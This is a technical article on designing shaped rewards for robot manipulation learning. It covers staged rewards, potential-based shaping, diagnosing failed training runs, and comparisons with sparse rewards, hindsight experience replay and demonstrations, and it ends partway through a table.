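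The two-armed stacking reward changes even more steeply. It can fall from nearly 7 to 0.5 or less if the second arm opens its gripper just before the blue cube is in place, but it rises to 10 if the gripper opens a moment later.

When a later sub-goal reverses an earlier one, the two rewards can also need very different weights. *Collaborative Loco-Manipulation for Pick-and-Place Tasks with Dynamic Reward Curriculum* (2025) trains robots that move around while handling objects, and its policy outputs a probability of grasping. An early stage rewards a high probability once the robot is holding the object, with a weight of 0.2. From stage 5 onwards, another term with a weight of 100 rewards a probability below 0.5.

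### Weights that affect other stages

If each stage must give more reward than the last, changing one stage can force changes in all the later ones. Suppose the six stages of the drawer task give up to 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 points per step. The robot is slow to open the drawer, so the engineer raises that stage's maximum from 2 to 4. Picking up the block now earns less than holding the drawer open, so the robot stops after opening the drawer. The engineer then has to raise the maximums for the four later stages too, unless the code calculates them automatically, as it did for the last stage of the ManiSkill2 cabinet door task.

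Stages also affect each other physically, because each one starts wherever the last one ended. A robot might learn to grip the handle from the left because that is quickest, but then its elbow would be in the way when it turned to the block. The grip would be causing the problem even though its reward was working as intended, and changing the reward terms for the block would not address that cause.

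Engineers can reduce these effects by separating the stages. *SUN* (2026) instructs a language model to adjust the weights of only one stage at a time, and divides the reward by the sum of the weights. Doubling every weight in a stage then doesn't change the reward, and adjusting the weights can't accidentally make a stage's reward larger than the next one's. The skills in *Multi-skill Mobile Manipulation for Object Rearrangement* all end with the arm in the same resting position, so the next skill has a predictable start. Returning the arm there takes extra movement and an extra term in every reward.

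The separation was still incomplete. The picking skill receives the object's starting position, which the simulator calculates while the drawer is shut. When the robot has to pick up the object, the drawer is open and the object has moved with it. This ambiguity could hurt performance, so the designers trained a separate set of skills for each household task.

Interaction between the rewards for different stages can be useful. In *Collaborative Loco-Manipulation for Pick-and-Place Tasks with Dynamic Reward Curriculum*, rewards from later stages encouraged the robot to move towards the target while it was still lifting the object. A robot that has to finish one stage before it learns anything about the next has no incentive to combine them.

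### Stacking Lego bricks in 2017

In an early example from DeepMind, *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. The arm had six joints and three fingers, and each episode lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds.

With a sparse reward, the robot could learn to grasp a brick or to stack one that started in its gripper. The first successful policies appeared after about 300,000 steps for grasping and about 200,000 for stacking. The sparse reward didn't work at all when the robot had to grasp the brick and then stack it.

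Popov and colleagues then compared three shaped rewards, training ten policies from different random starting weights in each condition:

| Reward | What the robot earns per step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 1 when stacked | No progress |
| Grasp | 0.25 when it has lifted the brick, 1 when stacked | Slowly learned to grasp |
| Reach and grasp | As above, plus 0.125 when close to the brick | Learned to grasp much faster, but not to stack |
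| Full composite | As above, plus up to 0.125 for approaching the brick and 0.25 to 0.5 for bringing it closer to the stacking position | Learned to stack |

The last two rows differ in the distance terms, which guide the robot from one sub-goal to the next. With the full reward, the robot learned the whole task in under 10 million steps, which would take less than ten hours on 16 physical robots.

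Later stages give larger rewards. A robot that hovered with the brick in the best possible position for all 150 steps would receive 0.5 per step, for a total return of 75. The researchers treated an average return above 100 as a sign of reliable stacking, so a robot couldn't meet that threshold by hovering alone.

They still had problems designing these terms. In one case, the robot didn't stack the brick because it would have lost the grasping reward before it received the stacking reward. By the inequality above, with the final values, a discount of 0.99 and 100 steps left, stacking would be worth up to 37 steps without any reward. But a robot that has never stacked a brick has experienced only the loss of the grasping reward. In another case, the robot learned a grasp that earned the grasping reward but was unsuitable for stacking. In a third, it flipped the brick over because the program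 measured the brick's height from the wrong point.

Popov and colleagues also simplified the reward by changing where episodes started. When they started some episodes with the brick already in the gripper, a few policies learned the full task from the grasp reward alone. When they started episodes at random points along the path of an already trained policy, every run succeeded with the sparse reward within a million steps. The second method needs a policy or a person that can already do the task.

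The researchers don't say how long the reward took to design, but they do say that rewards for such tasks may need considerable effort and experimentation. *Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation using Simulated Locomotion Demonstrations* (Kilinc, Hu and Montana, 2019) later cited the reward as a "thoroughly weighted 5-term reward formula" when arguing for methods that don't need one.

### How fast the work grows

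If the stages are separable, the work of writing a reward should grow roughly in proportion to the number of stages. It may grow more slowly because engineers reuse code. The drawer-closing reward in *Multi-skill Mobile Manipulation for Object Rearrangement* is almost a copy of the drawer-opening one. The two-armed stacking code uses the same scale factor in all five of its distance terms.

The number of sub-goals is a poor guide to how hard a particular reward is to design, because an engineer might well spend longer on one difficult sub-goal than on three easy ones. The two-armed stacking reward covers four stages with eight terms, fewer than the ten candidate terms for one cabinet door. Gripping a handle of unknown shape and swinging a door on its hinge is harder to describe than moving two identical cubes.

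Training time can grow faster than the amount of code, even when the stages don't interact. Suppose each stage takes two hours to learn once the robot can reach it, and the engineer tries four versions of the reward for each. If every run starts with an untrained robot at the beginning of the task, testing one version for stage 6 takes 12 hours, because the robot first has to learn the other five stages. Six stages then need 168 hours and twelve need 624. If the engineer can start the robot in the middle of the task, as Popov and colleagues did, the totals are 48 and 96 hours. Starting there is easy in a simulator, but on a physical robot somebody has to put a block in the gripper each time.

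Interactions between stages make the search larger. If each of the six stages has two weights and the engineer wants to try three values for each, there are nine combinations per stage, so 54 tests cover six independent stages. If any weight might affect any stage, there are 9<sup>6</sup> combinations, or 531,441. Real tasks fall between these extremes. Most of the interactions described above link a stage to the next, and a six-stage task has only five such links. But a bad grip on the block may cause no trouble until two stages later, and there are 15 pairs of stages to consider.

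No published study appears to have measured design hours against the number of sub-goals, so the evidence that more sub-goals add work is structural and indirect. Li and colleagues write that the effort of designing a good shaped reward "grows quickly with the complexity of the task", but they don't measure it, and they are arguing for an alternative to hand design. *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which learns staged rewards from videos, also describes hand design as time-consuming and brittle but gives no figure. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* looked at how long people take to choose a reward, but only in the food-and-water grid world.

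*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) provides the closest measurements, although it varied the number of environments instead of the number of sub-goals. Participants used sliders to set reward weights until a planned movement matched one on the screen. Thirty people did this for a grid world, and 60 for a robot arm that had to keep suitable distances from a person, a vase and a table. Each participant chose one set of weights for all the environments at once, and also chose separate weights for each environment, which software then combined.

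Designing a separate reward for each environment took 51.4% less time on average than designing one reward for all of them together, and it produced better rewards. According to Ratner and colleagues, this is because a change that corrects the robot's behaviour in one environment often breaks it in another. In further grid-world tests with three to nine environments, design time rose with the number of environments, and separate design saved a significant amount of time only with five environments. Separate design helped most when each environment contained three or four of the five features that the reward had to weigh. When every environment contained all five features, the two methods did about equally well.

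If stages behave like environments, dividing a task will save the most work when each stage needs only some of the reward terms. But the comparison is loose. Environments have no order, so the designer has no transitions to get right and the robot has no earlier stage to linger in. The participants, recruited from an online job site, could also see the correct movement and test their weights without training a policy, while an engineer working on the drawer would have to wait hours for each result.

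Published papers do little to fill the gap. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examined ten papers on self-driving cars, and only one fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending an episode.

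## How a shaped reward fails to train, and how to find the cause

If the success rate is still zero when training ends, the success curve alone doesn't show which of several causes is responsible. The reward may give its highest return to something other than the task. It may favour the task, but the policy is stuck in a local optimum, where any small change in behaviour lowers the return. One term may be so large that it hides the effect of the others. Or the reward may be fine and the run too short. Each cause needs a different remedy, since longer training won't help a robot that is already learning the wrong behaviour, and rewriting a sound reward throws away a run that only needed more training.

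### When the wrong behaviour earns the most

In the best-known case, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998, *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*) trained a program to keep a simulated bicycle upright and ride it to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but didn't penalise it for driving away. The program learned to ride in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it earned reward on the half of each circle that brought it closer to the goal and received no penalty on the other half.

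Klassen (2016), in slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the problem with a row of four positions and a goal beyond the last. Each step gives a reward of −1 and entering the goal gives 100, without discounting. To guide the learner, the designer adds 3 for every step forward along the row. A step forward now gives 2 and a step back still gives −1, so going forward and back again gives a net reward of 1. With no time limit, another round trip always increases the total reward, so the learner never goes to the goal.

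Which behaviour scores higher depends on the time limit. Going straight from the first position to the goal gives a total reward of 106. Going back and forth until time runs out gives 100 in a 200-step episode and 200 in a 400-step episode. An engineer who lengthens the episode because the robot seems short of time could therefore make the wrong behaviour score higher.

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from a grid world in which the learner has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. A language model wrote a reward that gave 0.02 for every forward step. The learner walked in circles and completed the task in about 5% of episodes. A robot that hovers at a handle because finishing would stop the reward has the same problem.

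### Potential-based shaping

One remedy for the row of positions is to charge 3 for every step back. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, generalised this idea. The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, which is higher for more promising states. When the robot moves from state *s* to state *s′*, it receives an extra reward of

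$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

To see what this adds to the return, write out the discounted sum over an episode that passes through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_N$:

$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big)+\big(\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)-\gamma\Phi(s_1)\big)+\dots+\big(\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\gamma^{N-1}\Phi(s_{N-1})\big)$$

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these all cancel. Mathematicians call such a sum telescoping. What remains is

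$$\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0)$$

If the episode goes on forever, γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the discounted potential of the current state shrinks to zero, and the discounted shaping rewards add up to −Φ(*s*₀). The robot can't influence this total because it depends only on the starting state. Shaping therefore changes every policy's return from a given start by the same amount, so the policies keep their ranking.

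Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the highest return the robot can expect after taking action *a* in state *s*. Shaping changes it to *Q*(*s*, *a*) − Φ(*s*). Since Φ(*s*) is the same for every action in that state, the best action doesn't change.

Klassen sets the potentials of the positions in the row to 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the potential of the goal to 9. A step forward still earns a reward of 2, but a step back now earns −4. A round trip therefore totals −2, as it did before the designer added any guidance.

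Potential-based shaping also removes the incentive to hover, as the drawer reward based on changes in distance did. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* contrasts potential-based shaping with an ordinary shaped reward, which gives the robot the current value of the potential Φ at every step. Suppose Φ is 5 when the gripper is at the handle and the discount factor γ is 0.99. For each step the gripper stayed there, the ordinary reward would be 5, and the potential-based reward would be 0.99 × 5 − 5, or −0.05.

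Ng and colleagues also proved that the potential form is necessary. Any other kind of extra reward can make a worse policy score highest in some environment, so using it safely requires knowing the environment. They traced several well-known shaping failures to rewards that lacked this form.

### What happens when the episode ends

Most robot training uses finite episodes, so the term γ<sup>*N*</sup>Φ(*s*<sub>*N*</sub>) doesn't vanish. It depends on the robot's final state, so it can change which policy is best.

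*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. Entering the good state gives a reward of 100 and entering the bad one gives 0, but the designer has assigned a potential of 10 to the good state and 1,000 to the bad one. If the previous state has a potential of 0 and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the learner receives 109.9 for entering the good state and 990 for entering the bad one. It will choose the bad state whenever γ is above about 0.1.

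The solution is to set the potential to zero in the state where an episode stops, even if a time limit stopped it. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that continue past it. If the potential is learned from data, the engineer has to impose this condition, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, because learning won't necessarily produce it.

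Setting the final potential to zero cancels the shaping reward the robot earned earlier in the episode. If the gripper is at the handle when time runs out, where Φ is 5, the shaping reward for the last step is −5. When the task's own reward is given only for success, a robot that almost opened the door ends up with the same return as one that never moved. For this reason, *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) keeps the final potentials in the hope of faster learning. This gives up the guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged.

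*Disentangled Planning and Control in Vision Based Robotics via Reward Machines* (Camacho, Varley and colleagues, 2020) allows the potential at the goal to be any constant, as long as it is the same for all goal states. The proof assumes that a failed attempt never ends. If a time limit cuts the attempt short, Grześ's extra term returns, and the potential at the cut-off has to be zero.

### What the guarantee leaves out

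The proof establishes which policy is best, but not how long an algorithm will take to find it. Müller and Kudenko (2025) tested learning speed in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, using the best potential available, the highest return obtainable from each state. With this potential, the right action always earns 0 and every wrong action earns less, so the learner should only need to look one step ahead.

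In a 25-by-25 grid, a Q-learning agent soon found its way from one corner to the other when all its estimates of *Q* started at 0. When they started at 1 or −1, it hadn't settled on a good route after 100,000 steps. With a starting value of 1, every action it tried looked worse than the untried ones, so it kept trying new ones. With −1, the first action it tried could look better than the rest, even if it was wrong.

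Choosing Φ is a problem in itself, because the ideal potential requires knowing the solution already. A rough estimate can still be useful. In an experiment from the 1999 paper that Klassen describes, a learner has to pick up four numbered flags in order and then reach a goal. The potential is

$$\Phi(s) = -\,\frac{5-n-0.5}{5}\,t$$

where *n* is the number of flags collected and *t* is an estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal. If *t* is 40, the potential starts at −36 and rises by 8 with each flag. This formula gives no guidance between flags, and the experimenters also tried a more finely tuned estimate. On a robot, the engineer would have to choose how much each grasp or drawer movement is worth, as with an ordinary shaped reward. Jiang, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal-Logic-Based Reward Shaping for Continuing Learning Tasks*, consider potentials difficult to build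 by hand because the designer needs detailed knowledge of the task and has to take the relative sizes of its rewards into account.

Even a sensible potential can discourage slow progress. At a potential of 5 and a discount of 0.99, the robot must raise the potential by more than 0.05 in one step to receive a positive extra reward. If it moves towards the handle more slowly than that, it gets a small penalty at each step. Müller and Kudenko propose adding a constant to all the potentials to correct for such effects. But the final potential has to stay at zero, so the correction can produce a large reward or penalty on the last step.

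### Stuck in a local optimum

A reward can give its highest return to the right behaviour and still teach the robot to avoid it. Suppose a gripper is next to a block with 100 steps left. Hovering there earns 0.5 per step, or 50 in all. If the robot tries to grasp the block and succeeds, it earns 2 per step, or 200. If it fails, it knocks the block away and earns 0.2 per step, or 20. When the chance of success is *q*, an attempt is worth

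$$200q + 20(1-q) = 20 + 180q$$

which is more than 50 only if *q* is above 1/6. A skilled robot that succeeds nine times out of ten would earn 182. But a beginner that succeeds once in 20 attempts averages 29, so training teaches it to make fewer attempts, and it gets less practice. Popov and colleagues' arm, which kept hold of its brick because it had only ever experienced the loss of the grasping reward, was in a similar position.

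Potential-based shaping wouldn't change this threshold, since it subtracts the same amount from the returns for hovering and trying. Reducing the return lost by failing would lower it. If the robot still earned 45 after a failed grasp, trying would have a higher expected return than hovering once the success rate passed about 3%, and the beginner would already be above that.

Knox and colleagues discuss the same difficulty with self-driving cars in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. If the penalty for crashing is large enough, an untrained car may correctly learn to stay parked, because it drives too badly to risk moving. They suggest starting from a better policy, or starting with a small collision penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves.

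### One term drowns out the others

A term with too large a weight can slow learning without changing the best policy. For example, a door-opening reward might heavily penalize the gripper's distance from the handle. If the robot's starting distance from the cabinet varies, the return might vary between episodes with a standard deviation of 50 points. A slightly better way of pulling the handle might add only 2 points, which would be hard to detect amid that variation.

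To notice that improvement reliably, the difference in average return should be about twice its standard error. With *n* episodes of each way of pulling, this means

$$2 = 2 \times 50\sqrt{2/n}$$

so *n* is 5,000. Comparing two ways of pulling the handle would take 10,000 episodes, the whole budget of a *ManiSkill* run. If the return varied by only 5 points, 50 episodes of each would do. Real algorithms are less badly affected than this, because they learn to predict some of the variation from the starting state and subtract it.

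A badly scaled term can also change which behaviour earns the most reward. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the example of a robot footballer that is rewarded for getting the ball as well as for scoring. If each touch is worth 0.1 and a goal is worth 10, a robot that touches the ball 200 times earns twice as much as one that scores once. Here the engineer has to rebalance the terms, whereas in the door example it might be enough to reduce the variation.

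### When the budget is too short

Suppose each of the six stages of the drawer task takes 400,000 steps to learn once the robot can do the stages before it. Learning the whole task then takes 2.4 million steps. If training stops after two million, the robot can do five of the six stages, but its success rate has been zero throughout.

Such a run shows only what happened in the first two million steps, so an engineer can't conclude from it that the reward doesn't work. Q-learning is guaranteed to find the best policy if it tries every action in every state infinitely often, but the guarantee doesn't specify how good its policy will be after any particular number of steps. Camacho and colleagues point out that deep Q-learning, which replaces the table of estimates with a neural network, has no such guarantee. It may still succeed, but nobody can rule out failure in advance.

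A flat success curve shows only that the robot didn't learn with this reward, this algorithm and this training budget. To argue that it would never learn, an engineer needs evidence about the reward or the algorithm, such as a calculation showing that circling the goal earns more than reaching it. A robot in a local optimum may still escape if it keeps exploring. If its chance of escaping is one in 100,000 per episode, about 10% of 10,000-episode runs will escape, and the rest will look as if they never would.

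Engineers often judge a reward after less training than the final run will get. Knox and colleagues suspect that this is usual in trial-and-error design, which would favour rewards that work quickly over rewards that work well in the end. Wang and colleagues used short test runs to guide a language model in revising its rewards. In a grid-world task called KeyCorridor, the final policies succeeded in 49% of episodes after tests of 300 episodes, 40% after tests of 500 and 100% after tests of 800. Each setting had only three seeds, so the difference between 49% and 40% means little, but all three seeds reached 100% with the longest tests.

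### Finding the cause

The cheapest checks need no training at all, so it makes sense to do them first. Knox and colleagues published eight sanity checks for reward functions. Four of them identify actual faults: unsafe shaping, returns that contradict people's preferences, a misplaced tolerance for risk, and loopholes that a policy can learn. The others are warning signs, such as missing or redundant terms. Combined with records from training, these checks can usually narrow down the cause:

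| Cause | Return of a scripted success | During training | If the run continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong behaviour earns the most | Lower than for the bad behaviour | Return rises, success doesn't | Robot gets better at the wrong thing |
| Local optimum | Higher | Return levels off far below the scripted success | Escape is possible but unlikely |
| One term too large | Usually higher | One term accounts for most of the variation in return | Slow improvement |
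| Budget too short | Higher | Robot is still reaching new stages at the end | Success eventually appears |

An engineer can check a shaped reward by comparing the return of a successful episode with that of some bad behaviour that seems likely. The engineer can script each episode, steer the robot through it by remote control, or use a planner. For example, the toy cabinet-door reward is higher in each later stage. In a 200-step episode, a robot might spend 20 steps reaching the handle at an average reward of −0.25, 30 steps opening the door at an average of 1.5, and 150 steps beside the motionless open door at 3, for a return of 490. A robot that reaches the handle and stays there at 1 per step gets a return of 175. The reward passes this check because the successful episode has the higher return.

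Suppose the engineer now changes the code so that the episode ends on success, but keeps the same reward function. The successful robot then receives the final reward of 3 only once, so its return drops to 43, which is less than it would get by hovering.

These figures leave out discounting, which can reverse the result again. With *ManiSkill*'s discount factor of 0.95, and counting from the moment the gripper reaches the handle, opening the door has a discounted return of 22.0 and hovering 20.0. The engineer should therefore compare returns using the discount factor and time limit from training. Knox and colleagues left discounting out because they wanted to know whether a reward described the task properly, not what a particular algorithm would maximise.

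"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" compares a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Of the nine published reward functions for which both returns could be calculated, seven gave the crash a higher return. The paper also calculates, for each of the nine, the crash rate above which staying parked earns a higher return than driving. In every case, that rate was at least as high as the paper's rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American driver.

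The same calculation can reveal a possible local optimum. In the block example, it shows that an attempt is worthwhile only if it succeeds more than 1/6 of the time. If the robot's attempts succeed far less often than that, the low success rate is a good explanation for why it has stopped trying.

Some bad behaviours appear only after training. Knox and colleagues recommend taking a recorded episode, changing it just enough to remove the unwanted behaviour, and comparing the two returns. If the original has the higher return, the robot has probably found a loophole in the reward.

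**Rank more than two episodes.** A reward can pass one comparison and fail another. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, measure how well a reward agrees with a person over a whole set of comparisons. Their trajectory alignment coefficient is

$$\sigma = \frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

*P* is the number of pairs on which the person and the reward agree, and *Q* is the number on which they disagree. *X*₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and *Y*₀ is the number tied only for the person. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

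In one example, a safe drive has a return of 10, staying parked has a return of 0, and a crash has a return of −50. A fourth option has a 90% chance of the safe drive and a 10% chance of the crash, so its average return is 4. The reward ranks this gamble above staying parked, while most people would choose to stay parked. The reward and people agree on the other five pairs of options, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

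Potential-based shaping doesn't change the coefficient if the episodes in each pair have the same distribution of starting states and no time limit cuts them short. In the food-and-water grid world, 12 varied episodes gave about the same scores as 1,200. Eleven practitioners choosing between two rewards picked the one that trained better policies 93% of the time when they could see the coefficient and 65% of the time when they couldn't. The "expert" ranking came from the task's own score, so the study doesn't show how well the coefficient works when the expert is unsure or inconsistent.

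A follow-up study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), asked 11 practitioners to tune eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. The weights in the standard reward differ enormously in size, so giving every term the same weight doesn't work. Six of the practitioners saw the coefficient, and policies trained on their final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time on average, compared with 20% for the five who didn't see it. The groups were small and results varied widely within them. The coefficient also saved little labour, since people who saw it adjusted the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others.

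A reward with a high coefficient is less likely to favour the wrong behaviour, but a robot may still fail to learn from it. The coefficient is based on comparisons of finished episodes and doesn't measure how hard it is to get from a bad episode to a good one.

Logging each reward term separately helps an engineer find out why training failed. In the total reward, a large distance penalty can hide whether the grasping term ever rose above zero. The log should include each term's average per episode and how much it varies. A term that never changes gives the robot no guidance, and one that varies 50 times as much as the rest may need a smaller weight. Two terms that always rise and fall together may be rewarding the same thing twice.

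The log should also record the task reward separately from the shaping reward. Of the ten self-driving papers that Knox and colleagues examined most closely, eight clearly used shaping, and none of those eight explicitly separated it from the task reward.

It helps to plot the success rate beside the return, because a rising return with no successes suggests that the robot is being rewarded for something other than the task. Wang and colleagues automated this check with a rule that raised a warning when the average return was above 0.5 and the success rate was below 20%. Another rule flagged the shaping as possibly too weak when the return and success rate were both below 0.1.

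The first rule caught rewards like the one for walking in circles, but it also gave false alarms. Switching the rule off in KeyCorridor raised the final success rate from 71% to 100% over three seeds, apparently because the rule had prompted the language model to rewrite rewards that were working. A robot that has learned five of six stages also has a high return and no successes. Plotting the furthest stage reached in each episode helps distinguish this robot, which keeps reaching new stages, from the circling one, which stays at the same stage while its return grows.

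One failed run may be due to an unlucky random seed, so it helps to repeat the training with different seeds. Even five failures are weaker evidence against the reward than they seem, because a reward that works in 45% of runs would still fail in all five about 5% of the time.

Running several rewards with the same seeds shows how much of the variation in results comes from the rewards and how much from the seeds. Wang and colleagues did this with five rewards and five seeds in the key-and-door task and attributed 96% of the variation to the rewards, although with so few runs the true share could have been as low as 66%. In that task, rewriting a failed reward made more sense than running it again. In their simulated robot tasks, a larger share of the variation came from training itself, so a new reward was less likely to help.

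**Extending one run** comes last because it takes the most time and may be inconclusive. The best candidate is the run that was still reaching new stages when it stopped. Tripling a two-million-step budget takes about ten more hours at the speed of the original *ManiSkill* simulator. If the robot starts to succeed, the budget was too short. If it doesn't, the engineer has learned only that six million steps weren't enough.

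## Comparisons with sparse rewards

If a robot keeps learning the wrong behaviour from a shaped reward, the engineer can drop the terms for partial progress and reward only success. The robot then earns no reward for hovering or circling, but it needs some successes to learn from. Researchers have found several ways to provide them, and some have trained the same robots with dense rewards for comparison.

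### Hindsight experience replay

Suppose a robot is told to push a box to point A and pushes it to point B instead. The attempt failed, but it shows how to push a box to B. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, turned this observation into a training method:

1. At each reset, the program chooses a target position for the box and gives it to the policy as an extra input.
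2. The robot makes its attempt. Its reward is 0 on steps where the box is close enough to the target and −1 on all others.
3. The program stores every step in memory, with the state, action, target and reward.
4. It then stores the same steps again with a different target, such as the place where the box ended up, and recalculates the rewards. In this copy, the attempt succeeded.
5. The training algorithm learns from random samples of both versions.

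The copied steps are valid training data because the target affects which actions the robot chooses but not how the box responds to them. The algorithm must be off-policy, meaning it can learn from actions that its current policy wouldn't have chosen. As the policy learns to reach more accidental targets, it also gets better at reaching the intended ones.

Andrychowicz and colleagues first tried hindsight replay on a puzzle in which the learner has to turn one row of zeros and ones into another by flipping one digit at a time. With 40 digits there are about a trillion possible rows, so random flipping almost never produces the right one. DQN, a standard algorithm, solved rows of up to 13 digits on its own and up to 50 with hindsight replay.

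"Hindsight Experience Replay" tested a simulated arm with seven joints on three tasks: pushing a box across a table with its fingers locked, hitting a puck so that it slid to a target beyond the arm's reach, and lifting a box to a point in the air. An attempt succeeded if the object ended within 7 cm of the target, or 20 cm for sliding. Over five random seeds, the training algorithm DDPG failed at all three tasks with the sparse reward. Adding a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states helped only slightly, and only on sliding. With hindsight replay, DDPG learned all three tasks almost perfectly. The best version used four substitute targets for each step, taken from places the object reached later in the same episode.

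Hindsight replay works only if the robot moves the object at least occasionally. If the box never moves, the substitute target is the box's starting position, and the relabelled copy of the episode shows only how to leave it there. This was a problem in pick-and-place, where random actions rarely grasp the box, so the researchers started half of the training episodes with the box already in the gripper. They later found that putting some targets on the table also worked.

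### Shaped rewards on the same tasks

Andrychowicz and colleagues also replaced the sparse reward with shaped ones of the form

$$r = \lambda\,|g - x|^p - |g - x'|^p$$

*Hindsight Experience Replay* tested shaped rewards of the form λ|*g* − *x*|ᵖ − |*g* − *x′*|ᵖ, where *g* is the target and *x* and *x′* are the object's positions before and after the action. Setting λ to 0 penalises the remaining distance, while setting it to 1 rewards any reduction in distance. Combining these with *p* = 1 and *p* = 2 gave four formulas. None of them produced a working policy for any of the three tasks, with or without hindsight replay.

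They suggest two reasons. One is that the reward and the test of success measure different things. With the formula that did best, the squared distance in metres with λ = 0, moving the box from 8 cm to 6 cm from the goal turns a failure into a success and raises the reward by 0.0028 per step. Moving it from 30 cm to 28 cm is still a failure but raises the reward by 0.0116, about four times as much.

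The other reason is that these rewards penalise the robot for moving the box the wrong way. A robot that can't yet control the box may therefore learn not to touch it, as happened in some runs. The gripper that hovers next to a block is stuck in the same kind of local optimum.

These shaped rewards were very simple. Until the gripper touches the box, all four formulas give the same reward whatever the robot does, so they help it find the box no more than a sparse reward would. Andrychowicz and colleagues also tried rescaling the distances, capping large ones and adding a term for moving the gripper towards the object, without success. They did not try a grasping term or stages, both of which Popov and colleagues used to stack Lego bricks, and they point out this difference themselves. They conclude that generic shaping works badly, at least in simple forms, and that a reward tailored to the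 task might take nearly as much work as programming the movement directly.

### A reward of −1 per step

Vasan and colleagues made a more even comparison, on a task for which a distance reward is a natural choice. A simulated arm with two joints had to bring its fingertip to a target, which was smaller in the hard version than in the easy one. They trained 30 policies with each of three rewards, using the same algorithm and settings:

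| Reward | What the robot receives | When the episode ends |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | Minus the distance to the target, or 1 inside it | After 1,000 steps |
| Contact | 1 inside the target, 0 elsewhere | After 1,000 steps |
| −1 per step | −1 at every step | When the fingertip reaches the target and has almost stopped |

With the −1 reward, the episode continues when the arm runs out of time. The program moves the arm to a new starting position, adds a penalty for the reset and keeps the same target. Suppose the limit is 100 steps and the reset penalty is 20. If the arm times out three times and then succeeds in 25 steps, its return is 3 × (−120) − 25, or −385.

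The robot learned fastest with the distance reward. Learning with a reward of −1 per step was slower and varied more between runs, but produced better final policies. These policies reached the target about three times as fast as the others in the easy version and twice as fast in the hard one, and they stayed on it for longer. When scored by the distance reward, they matched the policies trained on it in the easy version and beat them in the hard one. The distance reward therefore described the task adequately, but training with it didn't find the best policy.

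It is less clear that the −1 per step reward did better because it is sparse. The contact reward is also sparse, but policies trained with it did about as well as those trained on distance and worse than those trained with −1 per step. The −1 reward also had a different rule for ending the episode and was the only one of the three that required the arm to stop. Policies trained with the other two rewards had difficulty stopping at the target. A fairer test of sparseness would use the same ending rule for all three rewards.

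Vasan and colleagues' rule of thumb is that an untrained policy should hit the target at least 10 times in 20,000 steps. The rule comes from how their algorithm learns, by storing the latest 100,000 steps and drawing 256 of them for each update. At that minimum rate, one step in 2,000 reaches the target, so about one update in eight includes a success.

The number of hits depends on the time limit, which the engineer still has to choose. On one physical arm, limits of 3 and 6 seconds gave about 13 hits each, but a limit of 30 seconds gave fewer than 8. With a long limit, an arm that wanders into a useless position stays there longer before the next reset. Counting the hits took 13 to 33 minutes per robot.

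The four physical robots each had to move towards a visible target. One arm reached for a red blob on a screen and another for a bean bag on a table, while two small wheeled robots drove to a sticky note and a charger. Vasan and colleagues trained each robot five times. Their overall figure of two to three hours is approximate, since individual robots took from 1.1 to 4.4 hours, not counting resets and battery charging. On the two arms, the final policies were only marginally faster than ones trained with a dense reward for centring the target in the image.

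Reaching has a single sub-goal, which a randomly moving arm sometimes achieves by accident. Random movement no longer works when the robot has to open a drawer before putting a block inside, because each further sub-goal makes success less likely. The reward of −1 per step also gives the robot no incentive to keep the drawer open. Reaching involves no earlier work that the robot could undo, so these experiments can't show how well a sparse reward works when a drawer slides shut again.

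Hindsight replay doesn't fill this gap by itself, because most failed attempts at the drawer task end as they began, with the drawer shut and the block on the table. Replaying such an attempt with that outcome as the goal teaches the robot nothing about drawers.

### Adding demonstrations

A demonstration gives the algorithm a successful attempt before the robot succeeds on its own. If a person steers the robot through the whole task, the recording shows which states lead to success, and the algorithm can work backwards from the reward at the end.

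Nair and colleagues used 100 demonstrations recorded in virtual reality to train a simulated arm to stack blocks. They mixed 128 demonstrated steps into every batch of 1,024 steps from the robot's own attempts. They also trained the policy to imitate the demonstrated action in each state, but only where the algorithm estimated that this action was better than the policy's own. In some runs, they started episodes partway through a demonstration.

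They began with a reward for a finished tower only. For towers of four or more blocks, they also tried one that rises by 1 for each block in place. The first block starts in position, so a tower of six takes five placements:

| Blocks | Reward | Success | Success with mid-demonstration starts | Imitation alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Finished tower | 99% | 97% | 65% |
| 3 | Finished tower | 99% | 89% | 1% |
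| 4 | Finished tower | 1% | 54% | Not reported |
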